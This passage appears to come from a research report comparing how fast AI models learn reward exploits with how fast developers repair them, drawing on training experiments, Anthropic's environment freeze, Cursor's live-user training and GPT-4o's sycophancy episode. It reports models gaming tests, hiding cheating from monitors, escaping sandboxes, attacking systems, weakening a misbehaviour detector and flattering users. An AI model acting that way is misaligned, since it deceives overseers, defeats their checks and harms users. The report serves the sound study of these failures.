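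Deng and colleagues used environments with two loopholes. In the "overwrite" environment, as in Wu and Tang's, a model could supply its own test function. The prompt named the function but did not show its code. In the "lazy" environment, the prompt listed a few example tests and asked for the shortest possible code. Passing only those examples earned the full reward, so a model could copy the expected answers into its program. To avoid counting honest mistakes as hacks, they counted such a program only if it passed every example and failed every other test.

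The same starting model reached onset at very different times depending on the order of the tasks, the learning rate (the size of each update) and the number of attempts per task. Runs with the same settings also reached onset at different times, because the sampling is random. A single run is therefore weak evidence about how long a reward will last.

Raising the number of attempts per task from 16 to 32 or 64 could make onset come at an earlier training step, because a rare exploit is more likely to appear in a step with more attempts. But a step with 64 attempts per task contains four times as many attempts as one with 16, so an onset that is earlier in steps may not be earlier in hours or total attempts.

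Exploits began earlier when training started with the easiest problems, a common ordering, than under many of the alternatives. Deng and colleagues suggest that this ordering concentrates the hard problems near the end, where few correct solutions compete with an exploit. Their explanation agrees with what Wu and Tang found when they limited the rewards for honest work.

SimHack is a simulator that predicts the onset of hacking without running the training. It replaces the model's billions of parameters with three probabilities for each problem: that an attempt is correct, a hack, or neither. At each simulated step, it does the following.

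1. It takes the problems that the recipe schedules and draws random outcomes from their current probabilities.
2. It compares the rewards within each group, as GRPO does.
3. It changes the probabilities for all the problems, including those not in the batch, by amounts it has learned from real runs.

Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to predict the median onset for eight recipes for the larger one. Its predictions were off by 11.3 per cent on average. When they instead used five real runs of each recipe to predict five others, the error was 23.5 per cent. The simulator also ranked the recipes better, with a correlation of 0.85, compared with 0.67 for the real runs.

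One of the eight recipes, which used a low learning rate, makes both methods look more accurate than they are. Both predicted its onset with no error, probably because hacking never reached half of the attempts, so every run's last step was counted as its onset. Without that recipe, the simulator's average error would be about 13 per cent.

Deng and colleagues then designed several task orders by hand, picked the four that did best in the simulator and tried them in real training. Onset came 96.6 per cent later on average than with four standard orders, so D nearly doubled. The models also solved slightly more problems honestly before onset. But the loophole remained, and an evaluator would gain little without using the extra time to find it.

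### Does the starting frequency matter?

In these experiments, one starting model hacked more often than another before training but took longer to reach onset. Deng and colleagues conclude that the initial hacking rate does not determine when onset occurs, and they contrast this with Prime Intellect's finding that rarer words took longer.

Both findings can be true because the experiments differed. Prime Intellect changed only the word, keeping the model, the prompt and the size of the bonus the same, and every story that contained the word earned the bonus. In programming, a model that tampers often may do it less skillfully than one that tampers rarely, and the two may also differ in how many problems they can solve honestly. Wu and Tang's models, for example, tampered a great deal in the first ten steps and earned almost nothing by it.

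What seems to matter is how often an exploit both occurs and pays. Lyu and colleagues call this its *exposure*:

attempts per step × share of attempts that use the exploit × share of those that the judge accepts

To test the idea, they taught their model the 14 tricks before the main training, at frequencies they chose, and then trained it against seven different judges. An exploit took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first to take hold was the trick with the highest exposure. The trick that the judge accepted most often came first in only six of those runs, and the trick that the model used most often came first in only two.

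The time an exploit needed to take hold was roughly inversely proportional to its exposure. Each exploit earned between 234 and 804 rewards before it took hold. For example, an exploit that needs 400 rewards would take about 200 steps if it earned two per step, and about 40 if it earned ten. In practice both would be somewhat faster, because the exploit becomes more frequent during training. The number of rewards needed would also differ with other training settings. Lyu and colleagues count an exploit as established once it has risen by five percentage points, which is well before the point that Deng and colleagues treat as onset.

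Exposure can also help predict how soon a second exploit follows a repair. Lyu and colleagues made the judge reject the exploit that had taken hold the first time, then repeated the training from the start in two runs. Another exploit took hold only 10 steps later than the original had in one run, and 20 steps later in the other. Neither run tested a repair made partway through training, but the quick replacement resembles what happened at the job-training centres, which had a new way to choose closing dates almost as soon as the old one was gone.

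Rewarding good answers can also make an exploit more frequent by accident. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately biased an AI judge and trained a 4-billion-parameter model against it. On an instruction-following task, the model began to exploit a preference for certain words at step 116, for a certain layout at step 301, and for answers that praised themselves at step 478. Early in training, the preferred words had appeared slightly more often in good answers than in bad ones, and self-praise less often, so reinforcing good answers would also have reinforced the words.

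### From one task to the rest

A model uses the same weights for every task, so an exploit that is rewarded on one problem can appear on the others after the next update. Job-training centres, by contrast, each had to learn an exploit on their own.

SimHack can estimate how much hacking one problem encourages hacking on others. The strongest effect came from a problem about colouring a grid. One attempt hard-coded the answers to three examples and returned zero for everything else. Attempts like this were much rarer than honest but incorrect programs that happened to pass the examples, but they eventually dominated the training. A developer who looked only at the most common failures early in a run would have missed them.

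In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the exploit usually spread quickly once hacking began. In five of the six runs with hacking, its use rose by at least 40 per cent over the next 100 steps. In the other run, the exploit was a layout that was hard for the model to produce even when asked.

Some models, though, carry exploits from one problem to the next less readily. For *Investigating reward hacking*, the non-profit research group EleutherAI built about 750 programming problems with 26 types of exploit. It trained Qwen 3 models in many ways, and they learned to hack very slowly or not at all unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. In a follow-up, EleutherAI trained two Qwen models and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models on examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13. When told to hack, the larger Qwen model and the smaller GPT-OSS model each succeeded about 35 per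 cent of the time. Without that instruction, the GPT-OSS model still hacked in about a quarter of cases and the Qwen model in fewer than 5 per cent. EleutherAI suspects that the Qwen models learned slowly because they rarely generalize exploits without being told to hack.

Deng and colleagues also used Qwen 3 models, which hacked readily. One difference is that each of their environments had a single loophole that worked on every problem. The model that faced 26 types of loophole had fewer chances to practise any one of them.

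### Steps and hours

Training steps vary greatly in length, so they have to be converted to hours to be compared with the years in the historical cases. For Deng and colleagues, the table gives the average length of a whole run, which is an upper limit on the time to onset. For the two experiments without published times, it uses Deng and colleagues' pace for a model of the same size.

| Experiment | Steps | Time per step | Total time |
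|---|---|---|---|
| Prime Intellect, "forgotten" | 11 to half of the stories | At most 18 seconds | About 3 minutes |
| Prime Intellect, "copper" | 45 to half of the stories | At most 18 seconds | About 14 minutes |
| Deng and colleagues, overwrite loophole, small model | 239 in an average run | 50 seconds | Up to 3.3 hours |
| Deng and colleagues, overwrite loophole, larger model | 193 in an average run | 3.8 minutes | Up to 12 hours |
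| Wu and Tang | About 25 to the return of hacking | Unknown | Perhaps 1.5 hours |
| Wang and colleagues | 68 to 478 to the start of hacking | Unknown | Perhaps 4 to 30 hours |

Even 30 hours is about 1/300 of a year, so premise 4 is right about elapsed time for the exploits that these models found.

The models needed thousands of attempts to learn. One wrote 5,760 stories before "copper" was appearing in half of them, and Wu and Tang's models had written about 6,400 programs by step 25. The manager of a job-training centre could have worked out the advantage of a late closing date by reading the rule once. Training was still fast because the tasks were short and the algorithm can collect thousands of attempts in an hour. If each attempt took a day, 25 steps would take 25 days even with many attempts running in parallel, unless the algorithm started new attempts before the old ones had finished.

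### Exploits that nobody planted

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers planted the loophole and made sure the model could find it, so D is probably shorter in them than it would be for a typical flaw in a carefully built environment. But a commercial developer may train on many environments at once, and one easily found flaw is enough to start the process.

Evidence from real training environments is scarcer. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025), an Anthropic study, used coding environments from the company's own model training. It found that models that learned to hack these environments went on to behave badly in unrelated tests. But the researchers first told the models about the exploits, either in the prompt or in training documents. The study is therefore more informative about what hacking leads to than about how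 long an unaided model needs to discover an exploit.

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, March 2026) describes an attempt to reproduce that result at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, with four open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. When the prompt described three exploits and asked the models not to use them, all four learned to hack. When the models' only source of information about the exploits was a set of about 70,000 artificial documents, two learned to hack and two never did, even though the researchers had enlarged the groups of attempts to encourage exploration. The two that never learned to hack belonged to the GPT-OSS family, which had generalized exploits more readily than Qwen in EleutherAI's tests, so results for one family of models evidently depend a good deal on the set-up.

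Most of the other models had 4 billion parameters or fewer, which is tiny by commercial standards. A larger model can find exploits that a small one can't, but it can also solve more problems honestly, which gives training more honest solutions to reinforce instead of hacks. The experiments don't show which effect is stronger. Even if honest solving has the stronger effect, a developer that chooses harder problems as its models improve would lose some of that protection.

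Researchers also knew exactly what to look for, so they could name the step at which hacking began. OpenAI had no such detector when its models, from GPT-5.1 onwards, began mentioning goblins and gremlins more often in their metaphors. The company traced the habit to one of the many small incentives that shape a model's behaviour (*Where the goblins came from*, 2026). No test score fell, and the habit became hard to miss only over several generations of models. For a flaw like this, D could last only hours and the developer would still not know when it had ended. The next section covers Anthropic's account of its 2026 training runs, which also concerns loopholes that nobody had planted, and a later section covers training on live users (*Do evaluators keep up after a model is released?*).

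## Do developers repair faulty rewards in time, and do the repairs last?

Premise 5 is that noticing and repairing exploits do not speed up to match the optimizer. Few companies that train models have said how long their repairs take. The main exception is Anthropic, which published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* on 31 August 2026, a month after disclosing that Claude models had broken into other organisations' computers during security tests.

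### Anthropic's rollback and freeze

Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended to hack its rewards, and Anthropic didn't detect this until late in training. The company then began to build tools that monitor for bad habits during reinforcement learning. The first were a handful of classifiers, which sort transcripts by whether they show a certain behaviour. Over several generations of models, these tools grew into an automated review of every environment before and during a training run.

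In February 2026, Anthropic noticed two odd habits in Claude Mythos Preview during training. The prompts in some environments mentioned a reviewer, and the model had begun to address notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that had no reviewer. It had also learned to exploit a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a *checkpoint* (a saved copy of the model's weights) from before the habits appeared, changed the environments, and resumed training.

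By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and a person had to decide what to do about each one the monitors flagged. Hacks and configuration errors piled up faster than staff could filter them out or fix them. The company also discovered that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Anthropic tries to avoid this because a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to hide its real reasoning.

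In April Anthropic stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month. Some staff rebuilt the software that runs the environments, while the people who wrote the environments tested and fixed them. Every repaired environment had to pass a new review before it could return to training. During the freeze the company flagged over 10 per cent of the environments in its production mix. The problems ranged from reward hacking to broken tasks, so the share with an exploitable reward was smaller.

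Some problems remained after the overhaul. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which kept faulty environments in training longer, and the monitors missed other faults. After the summer's break-ins, the company paused its higher-risk environments for several weeks. Some were still waiting for manual review at the end of August.

### Which part of the repair is slow?

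Repair lag here is the time it takes for a monitor to flag an environment, a person to decide whether the flag is correct, and somebody to fix the fault.

Developers can now notice faulty rewards quickly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes an automated review of several hundred thousand training transcripts. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, summarised them and rated how worrying each summary was, and researchers read summaries at many points during training. The review found that Mythos Preview occasionally got round network restrictions and downloaded data that let it skip the work. It succeeded in about 0.01 per cent of training episodes. At that rate, a random sample of 300,000 transcripts would contain about 30 such cases, while a person who read only 100 would have about a 1 per cent chance of seeing one.

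A monitor tends to find only the faults it was set up to look for. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, reports that the scorers had access to the chain of thought in about 8 per cent of Mythos Preview's training episodes. The same fault had already affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. At 8 per cent, a check of 100 random episodes would almost certainly have found it. Redwood Research guesses that noticing the fault should have taken someone a few hours, and building a process to prevent it a couple of weeks.

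Anthropic had found a separate and much smaller error of the same kind in Opus 4.6, affecting fewer than one sample in 10,000, but that discovery didn't lead it to the larger fault. Redwood Research says the company placed little weight on the chain of thought in its safety assessments, so the lapse may reflect its priorities more than its general competence. The problem also continued after Mythos Preview. Webull, an investment platform, reports that Anthropic later estimated the leak at 2.7 per cent or more of training episodes for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that new controls should bring it below 0.1 per cent. Some of that training may have happened before the April repairs.

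For flaws that the monitors did recognise, human judgement was probably the bottleneck by the spring of 2026. Anthropic doesn't say how many flags were waiting, but an invented example shows how a small shortfall builds up. If the monitors flag 20 environments a week and reviewers can decide on 15, 100 flags are waiting after 20 weeks. A new flag then waits nearly seven weeks, although each decision takes no longer than before. Freezing all changes helps because it stops new environments from joining the queue.

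Reviewers with a long queue also have a reason to dismiss flags, especially if many are false alarms. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag, which will probably slow each decision. It also expects to make the monitors more precise, which would reduce the number of flags to review.

| Fault | Time to notice it | Time to repair it | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking in Sonnet 3.7 | Until late in training | Unknown | Unknown |
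| Mythos Preview's notes to a reviewer and excess disclaimers | At most three days of training | Unknown, plus three days of training to repeat | Nothing reported |
| Faulty environments in spring 2026 | Unknown, and longer where reviewers dismissed flags | About a month | Some faulty environments |
| Leaked chain of thought | Training of at least three models | Part of the April freeze | Perhaps the leak in Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |

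In the second case, even if the company needed two weeks to change the environments, L was about 150 times shorter than the seven years the Department of Labor took to replace its employment rate. Premise 5 is therefore wrong if it means that L has not changed. But D has fallen at least as much, from under a year for the job-training centres to between a few minutes and about 30 hours in the training experiments. On these rough figures, the ratio of L to D has not improved, and for the leaked chain of thought it was far worse.

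The number of environments is growing too. Cursor, which makes a popular coding tool, says in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that it trained this model on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it used for the previous version. In one kind of task, an AI agent deletes a feature from a working program and the model has to write it again, with the program's tests as the reward. As the model began to solve most of its problems, Cursor selected and created harder ones.

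Some of these tasks had flaws that Cursor hadn't expected. In one, the model found a cache file left behind by a program that checks data types, deciphered its format, and recovered the signature of the deleted function (its name and inputs). In another, it decompiled Java bytecode, the machine-readable form of a program, to reconstruct an outside library's interface. Both were impressive engineering, but they let the model look up what it was supposed to work out.

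Cursor found these exploits with AI monitoring agents and does not report repair times. Its account supports the claim that more and harder tasks bring unexpected exploits, but provides little evidence about L. If the share of faulty tasks stays the same, a 25-fold increase in tasks brings 25 times as many faults, and human reviewers would need to work 25 times as fast to keep the queue from growing.

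### Going back to a checkpoint

A developer that finds a faulty reward can stop the run, restore an earlier copy of the model, repair the environment and try again. The Department of Labor couldn't do the same with its training centres, because their managers would still remember what they had learned since 1982 about closing dates. A developer can also freeze its environments for a month, whereas Medicare could hardly have stopped paying hospitals while it corrected its prices.

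Rollback is already standard advice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises developers who discover an exploit to return to the last clean checkpoint, hold the model closer to its original behaviour from then on, and add the exploit to the bad examples used to train the reward model. (A *reward model* is an AI model that learns from people's comparisons which answers they prefer, and then supplies the reward.) The guide also recommends updating the reward model every 2,000 steps, which would have been too late for every exploit that took hold in the experiments described earlier.

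If the developer always rolls back to a clean checkpoint, the period of gaming never becomes part of the finished model, and L / (D + L) instead measures wasted training. A run that loses three days for every 27 days of progress wastes a tenth of its computing time. An institution with the same ratio would have spent a tenth of its time making decisions based on bad figures.

Training a model to behave better after it has learned to hack seems to work less well. The Decoder reports that in Anthropic's 2025 study of reward hacking, such training made the model behave well in chat but didn't stop it from misbehaving in programming tasks. A developer who tested the model only in chat would have thought the repair had worked.

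However, rollback can't undo anything a model has already done outside its training. Anthropic released an early version of Mythos Preview to its own staff on 24 February, the same month as the rollback, after a 24-hour safety review. According to the system card, the most worrying behaviours appeared only during this internal use. Rollback also doesn't remove text written by the discarded version if the developer has used that text elsewhere. Redwood Research warns that later models could partly inherit hidden reasoning from transcripts that developers use to start training them.

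The restored model's environments also still have all their other flaws, and another exploit may soon replace the one the developer removed, as happened in Lyu and colleagues' repeated runs.

Repeated rollbacks select for exploits that the monitor misses. If a set of environments contains ten exploits and the monitor detects nine, a developer who removes each detected exploit will end up with a model that uses the tenth. The monitor then flags nothing, so the developer has no reason to roll back again.

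Developers may also use the affected model to build the monitor. The Decoder reports that when researchers in Anthropic's 2025 study asked their reward-hacking model to help write code for the study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misbehaviour.

### Do repairs add up?

The earlier calculation showed that total harm is limited if a measure has a limited number of exploits and every repair is permanent. Several experiments bear on whether repairs to a reward accumulate in this way.

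The most encouraging result comes from *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025). The paper presents a method called Preference-Based Reward Repair, which assumes that a developer has written a reward that is mostly right but too generous in a few situations. For example, a traffic controller that earns points for the average speed of cars may learn to block the slip road, so that nobody can join the motorway and slow the traffic.

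1. Train a system on the current reward.
2. Show a person pairs of attempts, one by this system and one by an older or simpler system that behaves acceptably, and ask which is better.
3. Use all the answers collected so far to calculate a correction, and add it to the original reward.
4. Repeat with the corrected reward.

Suppose blocking the slip road earns 60 points, letting cars merge earns 50, and the person prefers to let cars merge. The method could raise the score for merging or lower the score for blocking, but it is biased toward the second because most reward hacking comes from rewards that are too high. It is designed to leave the original reward unchanged where it already matches the person's preferences.

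On a set of standard reward-hacking problems, this method matched or beat every alternative that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried, and it needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. They also proved that, for a version of the method, the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. But the proof assumes a small, simple world in which the true goal is a weighted sum of features that the developer already knows. In the experiments, a formula based on the true reward stood in for the person, so it could detect any exploit it was given.

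Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied repeated repair in language models. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), training a small language model against a reward model. They then collected comparisons of its new answers, retrained the reward model on them, and repeated the cycle. A much larger reward model stood in for the human judges, so they could measure true quality throughout.

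Over four rounds, the reward model became harder to exploit and answers improved. In the first round, once the model being trained had moved far enough from its starting point, its true score collapsed below zero. In the fourth round, models that had restarted from the original version kept scores above zero at the same distance. But improvement slowed after the third round, and some exploitation remained after the fourth with every method the researchers tried.

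The repairs accumulated more when Wolf and colleagues kept all the old comparisons from one round to the next. A reward model trained only on the latest comparisons did worse, presumably because it lost some of what it had learned in earlier rounds. But keeping them all means that retraining takes more computation every round.

Wolf and colleagues got poor results when they carried over the language model itself from one round to the next. The model could not recover after it exploited the reward a second time, and its average true score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Blending it with its earlier weights helped on average but did not fix the worst cases. Restarting from the original model each round was the most reliable choice, which is further evidence for rollback, but it discards anything useful the model has learned since.

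Apart from the stand-in for the human judges, these models were all tiny, with at most 410 million parameters. A more recent experiment with a 35-billion-parameter model found a similar limit. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained the model to write stories and reply to people seeking mental-health support. Every five training steps, another AI model read 32 of its attempts and could add one penalty for a habit that the reward model seemed to favour.

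The penalties helped. In counselling, training without penalties raised the reward, but the score on an independent test fell from a peak of 3.69 to 3.39. With penalties, the score peaked at 3.92 and was still 3.84 late in training. But each penalty had a narrow effect. The share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" rose just as it had without penalties, until a penalty explicitly covered that word. Rare habits disappeared within a few steps, but the most common ones persisted at a low level to the end, so their penalties had to stay in force, and the list of penalties kept growing.

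Baldo and colleagues also retrained the reward model on the bad habits they had discovered, but this did not prevent hacking either. A reward model learns patterns from examples, and correcting the known bad patterns leaves others that a model can learn to exploit during training.

A repair designed for one kind of task can occasionally work on others. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained one model to exploit rewards and another to detect the exploits. A detector trained on one kind of task helped suppress exploits in others. Exploitation also spread across tasks, as a model that had learned to game programming tasks became more inclined to flatter users.

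### A skill that outlasts the repair

If a developer repairs a reward without rolling back the model, the model keeps its experience, just as the training centres kept theirs when the rules changed. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) looked for such lasting experience in a 14-billion-parameter language model. They found a skill they call PRIME, after the initials of their paper's title, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*.

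The model trained on programming problems with an incomplete set of tests. It could cheat by returning an object that tests as equal to any answer, ending the test program early, or tampering with the tests' configuration. The researchers used a complete set of tests to check whether a program really worked.

At regular intervals, the researchers showed programs that cheated to the model and asked whether each program solved the problem, whether the tests would accept it, and, if so, what the tests failed to check. Two other AI models graded the answers. The PRIME score is the share of these programs for which all three answers earned high marks.

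The model became fairly good at judging correctness by about step 27, at predicting what the tests would accept by step 47, and at explaining the exploits by step 103. It did not cheat in at least a quarter of its own attempts until step 164.

At about step 180, when the model was cheating in 40 per cent of attempts and scored 0.74 for PRIME, Beigi and colleagues made several copies of it and continued training them with different rewards. They did not tell the model about the change.

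| Reward after step 180 | Cheating | PRIME score at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Same incomplete tests | Rose towards 65 per cent | 0.78 |
| Two of the three exploits blocked | Moved to the third, which reached 49 to 61 per cent of attempts after 60 steps | Not given |
| Complete tests | Fell to 6 per cent in 20 steps, then to 3 per cent | 0.71 |
| Random numbers | Between 4 and 7 per cent | Fell towards 0.15 |

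Blocking two of the three exploits had almost no effect. A complete repair worked quickly, but only while it was in place. When the researchers brought back the faulty tests after 80 steps with the complete ones, the model was again cheating in a quarter of its attempts within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. For a developer with many environments, this means a model may exploit the next faulty one much sooner than the first.

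Beigi and colleagues link the fast relapse to the skill that remained. A simpler explanation may be that the model was still cheating in 3 per cent of attempts when the faulty tests returned, since an exploit that frequent spreads quickly in any case. The experiment can't separate the two explanations. A high PRIME score is also not bad behaviour in itself, because a good programmer could answer the same three questions without ever cheating.

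The score looks more useful as a warning sign. Among checkpoints where the model cheated in fewer than 5 per cent of attempts, the cheating rate 20 steps later was still about 5 per cent for those with low scores but 37 per cent for those with high scores. A developer who rolls back to the last checkpoint without visible cheating might therefore restore a model that is about to start again. It would be safer to go back further, or to test the checkpoint for the skill first.

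Larger models do something similar. OpenAI notes that training checkpoints of several leading models reason explicitly about what their grader will reward, without special prompting. Mythos Preview's notes to an imaginary reviewer look like a clumsy version of this reasoning.

### Penalties and concealment

A developer can remove an exploit from an environment, or leave it there and penalise the model for using it. Penalising detected cheating can teach a model to hide it, as Baker and colleagues reported in 2025.

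Suppose an exploit earns 1 point, detection subtracts 1 point, and honest work earns 0.5 on average. If the monitor catches 90 per cent of plain cheating, plain cheating earns an average of 0.1, so the model does better to work honestly. If the monitor catches only 20 per cent of disguised cheating, disguised cheating earns 0.8, and training will favour it once the model happens to try it. Closing the loophole would reduce the reward for both kinds of cheating to zero.

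Penalties for cheating can work well when a detector reliably catches it. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tested them in a small environment where the researchers could always tell whether the model had cheated. Cheating stayed below 20 per cent, and the model kept getting better at the real task. Removing examples of cheating from the data used to train the model before reinforcement learning also helped, keeping cheating near zero throughout. Few production environments have such a detector, and a developer that had one could usually build it into the reward from the start.

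Models can also conceal cheating when nothing rewards the concealment. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), four models learned to hack programming tasks. Two of them hid or disguised the hacking in their written reasoning about 30 per cent of the time, and the other two nearly always did. Telling models not to hack delayed and reduced the hacking but did not prevent it.

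In a few of Mythos Preview's training episodes, researchers who examined the model's internal activity found signs that it was considering how a grader would score its work, although its written reasoning didn't mention this. In one case, according to the system card, it was considering how to keep the grader from noticing certain actions. Written reasoning can also mislead a monitor without deliberate concealment. When Anthropic later tested new monitors on the summer's break-ins, those that read the chain of thought would have missed the most serious one, because the model repeatedly stated that its surroundings were simulated and the monitors treated that claim as true.

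### What unrepaired exploits teach

Anthropic trained a model of its large Opus class on 80 of its own faulty environments to see what happens when nobody repairs the rewards. Models had exploited some of these environments in real training runs, and reviewers had found the rest exploitable.

The resulting model was strongly motivated to get high scores and willing to cause harm to get them. In simulated tests it broke out of its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it) and attacked the company's internal systems and outsiders' systems. It tampered with its own reward, gave advice on making biological weapons when this would satisfy a grader, and repeatedly tried to evade safety monitoring so it could cheat. Anthropic ran the cybersecurity simulations on the model as it was before this training and on several of its public models, and none behaved as badly.

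The comparison with the earlier version of the same model is good evidence that the faulty environments caused the change. It is less clear how much effect a smaller share of faulty environments would have. All 80 environments were exploitable, while Anthropic flagged a little over a tenth of its production mix, some of it for reasons other than exploitability. Another AI model simulated the results of every action, so nobody knows whether the tested model would have done the same to real systems.

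Anthropic suspects that its repairs prevented worse incidents and that the faults it missed contributed to the break-ins, but its own follow-up gives this only limited support. Anthropic searched its training for the source of the biased reasoning behind the most serious break-in, in which the model explained away signs that it was on the real internet. It found examples in training transcripts, but they did not become more common as training went on, so the environments don't seem to have rewarded the habit directly. Anthropic could not identify a single root cause, but it found that adding environments designed to teach good behaviour made biased reasoning less common. It expects reward hacking to become harder to reduce as models advance.

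## Do evaluators keep up after a model is released?

A developer that finds a faulty reward during training can return to an earlier checkpoint and loses mostly computing time. After release, people act on the model's answers and other AI agents build on its work, so the same delay in finding the fault does more harm. Gaming also continues after release. Some developers keep training the model on its interactions with users, agents copy exploits from one another, and the tests that outsiders use to judge models gradually stop working.

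### Training on live users

Cursor keeps training its coding model, Composer, on the reactions of the people who use it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe the cycle:

1. Cursor gives users the current checkpoint and collects billions of tokens (words and fragments of words) from their sessions.
2. Software turns the users' reactions into rewards.
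3. The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights.
4. The new checkpoint takes a set of tests, and Cursor releases it if it has not become noticeably worse.

Cursor keeps the whole cycle to about five hours because reactions to an older version of the model are harder to learn from and make training more likely to strengthen a habit beyond the point where it helps. In a trial with Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28 per cent and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 per cent.

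Five hours is slow for a training step, though quick for a product release. If each cycle amounts to one update, an exploit that needs 45 updates, as "copper" did, would take more than nine days to become common. An exploit might need fewer updates at Cursor, because each one draws on far more attempts. People are part of this loop and can take up to an hour to react, so D is probably longer than in a simulation. The developer can also inspect the model before every release.

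Composer found at least two exploits. One involved tool calls, the commands a model uses to read a file or run a program. Cursor was discarding every example that contained an invalid call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on purpose when it was likely to fail a task, to avoid a bad mark. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Jackson and colleagues don't say how they noticed the problem.

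The other exploit was harder to distinguish from good behaviour. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and Composer could not lose points for code it had not written. It began to ask the user clarifying questions instead of making edits that looked risky. A good programmer does this when instructions are ambiguous, but the reward never made asking too many questions worse than editing, so the model edited less and less. Cursor spotted the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

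Neither account includes dates. Once Cursor understands a fault, it can presumably release a corrected model within a cycle or two, so most of L must be the time Cursor takes to notice the fault.

### What users notice

Jackson and colleagues think training on live users makes reward hacking a bigger risk but also harder for the model to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats scores higher. Real users will object because they want their work done, so each attempted hack becomes a kind of bug report. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a model that earns more of it is better by definition.

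That "if" assumes away the problem, since a model can hack a reward only where the reward differs from what people want. Both of Cursor's exploits arose from such a mismatch. Users who got a broken tool call were probably annoyed, but Cursor's software discarded the evidence. Users who got a clarifying question may not have minded, because one question is reasonable. The problem with the questions showed up only in the editing rate across many sessions, which no single user could see.

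Users catch a fault if they see it, dislike it and react in time, and if their reaction affects the reward. A program that crashes on its first run usually meets these conditions, but a security hole doesn't, because nobody sees it until an attacker uses it. Cursor also judges its model by how many edits stay in the code, and a bad edit can stay there because nobody reads it. If someone finds the fault a month later, the model has already been through more than 140 further cycles.

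Cursor expects that its agents will work for several hours between replies. It hopes for fewer but clearer reactions, because users will be judging a finished result instead of a single edit. Judging finished results should expose some exploits, such as putting off difficult work, but each judgement will also cover more work that the user hasn't looked at.

Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified reports of misbehaving agents from public posts. An AI model sorted them into categories. Overeagerness appears in 43.4 per cent of the reports and destructive actions in 17.2 per cent, while only 2.4 per cent mention faked metrics and 1.2 per cent tampering with tests. Agents may rarely fake metrics or tamper with tests when they work for real users, but we would also expect these figures if people notice a deleted folder more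 readily than a weakened test.

### An exploit that users liked

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this reward and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

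Before release, OpenAI's standard tests of the update gave good results, but none of them measured sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, even though the company's published rules for its models discourage it. A small number of users tried the update and seemed to like it, but some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed these few testers' impressions against the good figures and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that OpenAI had deployed a model whose goals clearly differed from the ones it wanted.

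OpenAI repaired the problem quickly. The release finished on a Friday, and by Sunday the company could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days. L was longer because the model had learned to flatter before OpenAI tested it, but the company doesn't say how much longer.

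Users' ratings had rewarded the flattery, and users in the trial had approved of it, but user feedback then helped to end it within days. One possible reason for the change is that users rate one answer at a time, and a compliment that is pleasant in a single answer becomes irritating or alarming when repeated over many. If so, a developer who uses ratings both to train a model and to check the result will miss this kind of exploit at both stages.

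Five days is a short lag, but 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A cycle like Cursor's could have produced 24 new checkpoints in those five days. If ratings had been the reward, each checkpoint might have flattered people a little more than the last.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to let faults in a model's behaviour block a release, even when its test results are good. The sycophancy test addresses one known exploit. The second change is more general, but it depends on someone noticing that a model seems odd, and it did not stop OpenAI's later models from developing a habit of mentioning goblins.

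### Agents that copy one another

An exploit can also spread without further training, because an agent can read about it in another agent's work. Vaid (2026) tested this in 17 preregistered experiments, reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. The experiments involved about 20,000 agents, counting each agent once per round it took part in.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and allowed them to stop and report a fault. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by writing the wrong answer into its program.

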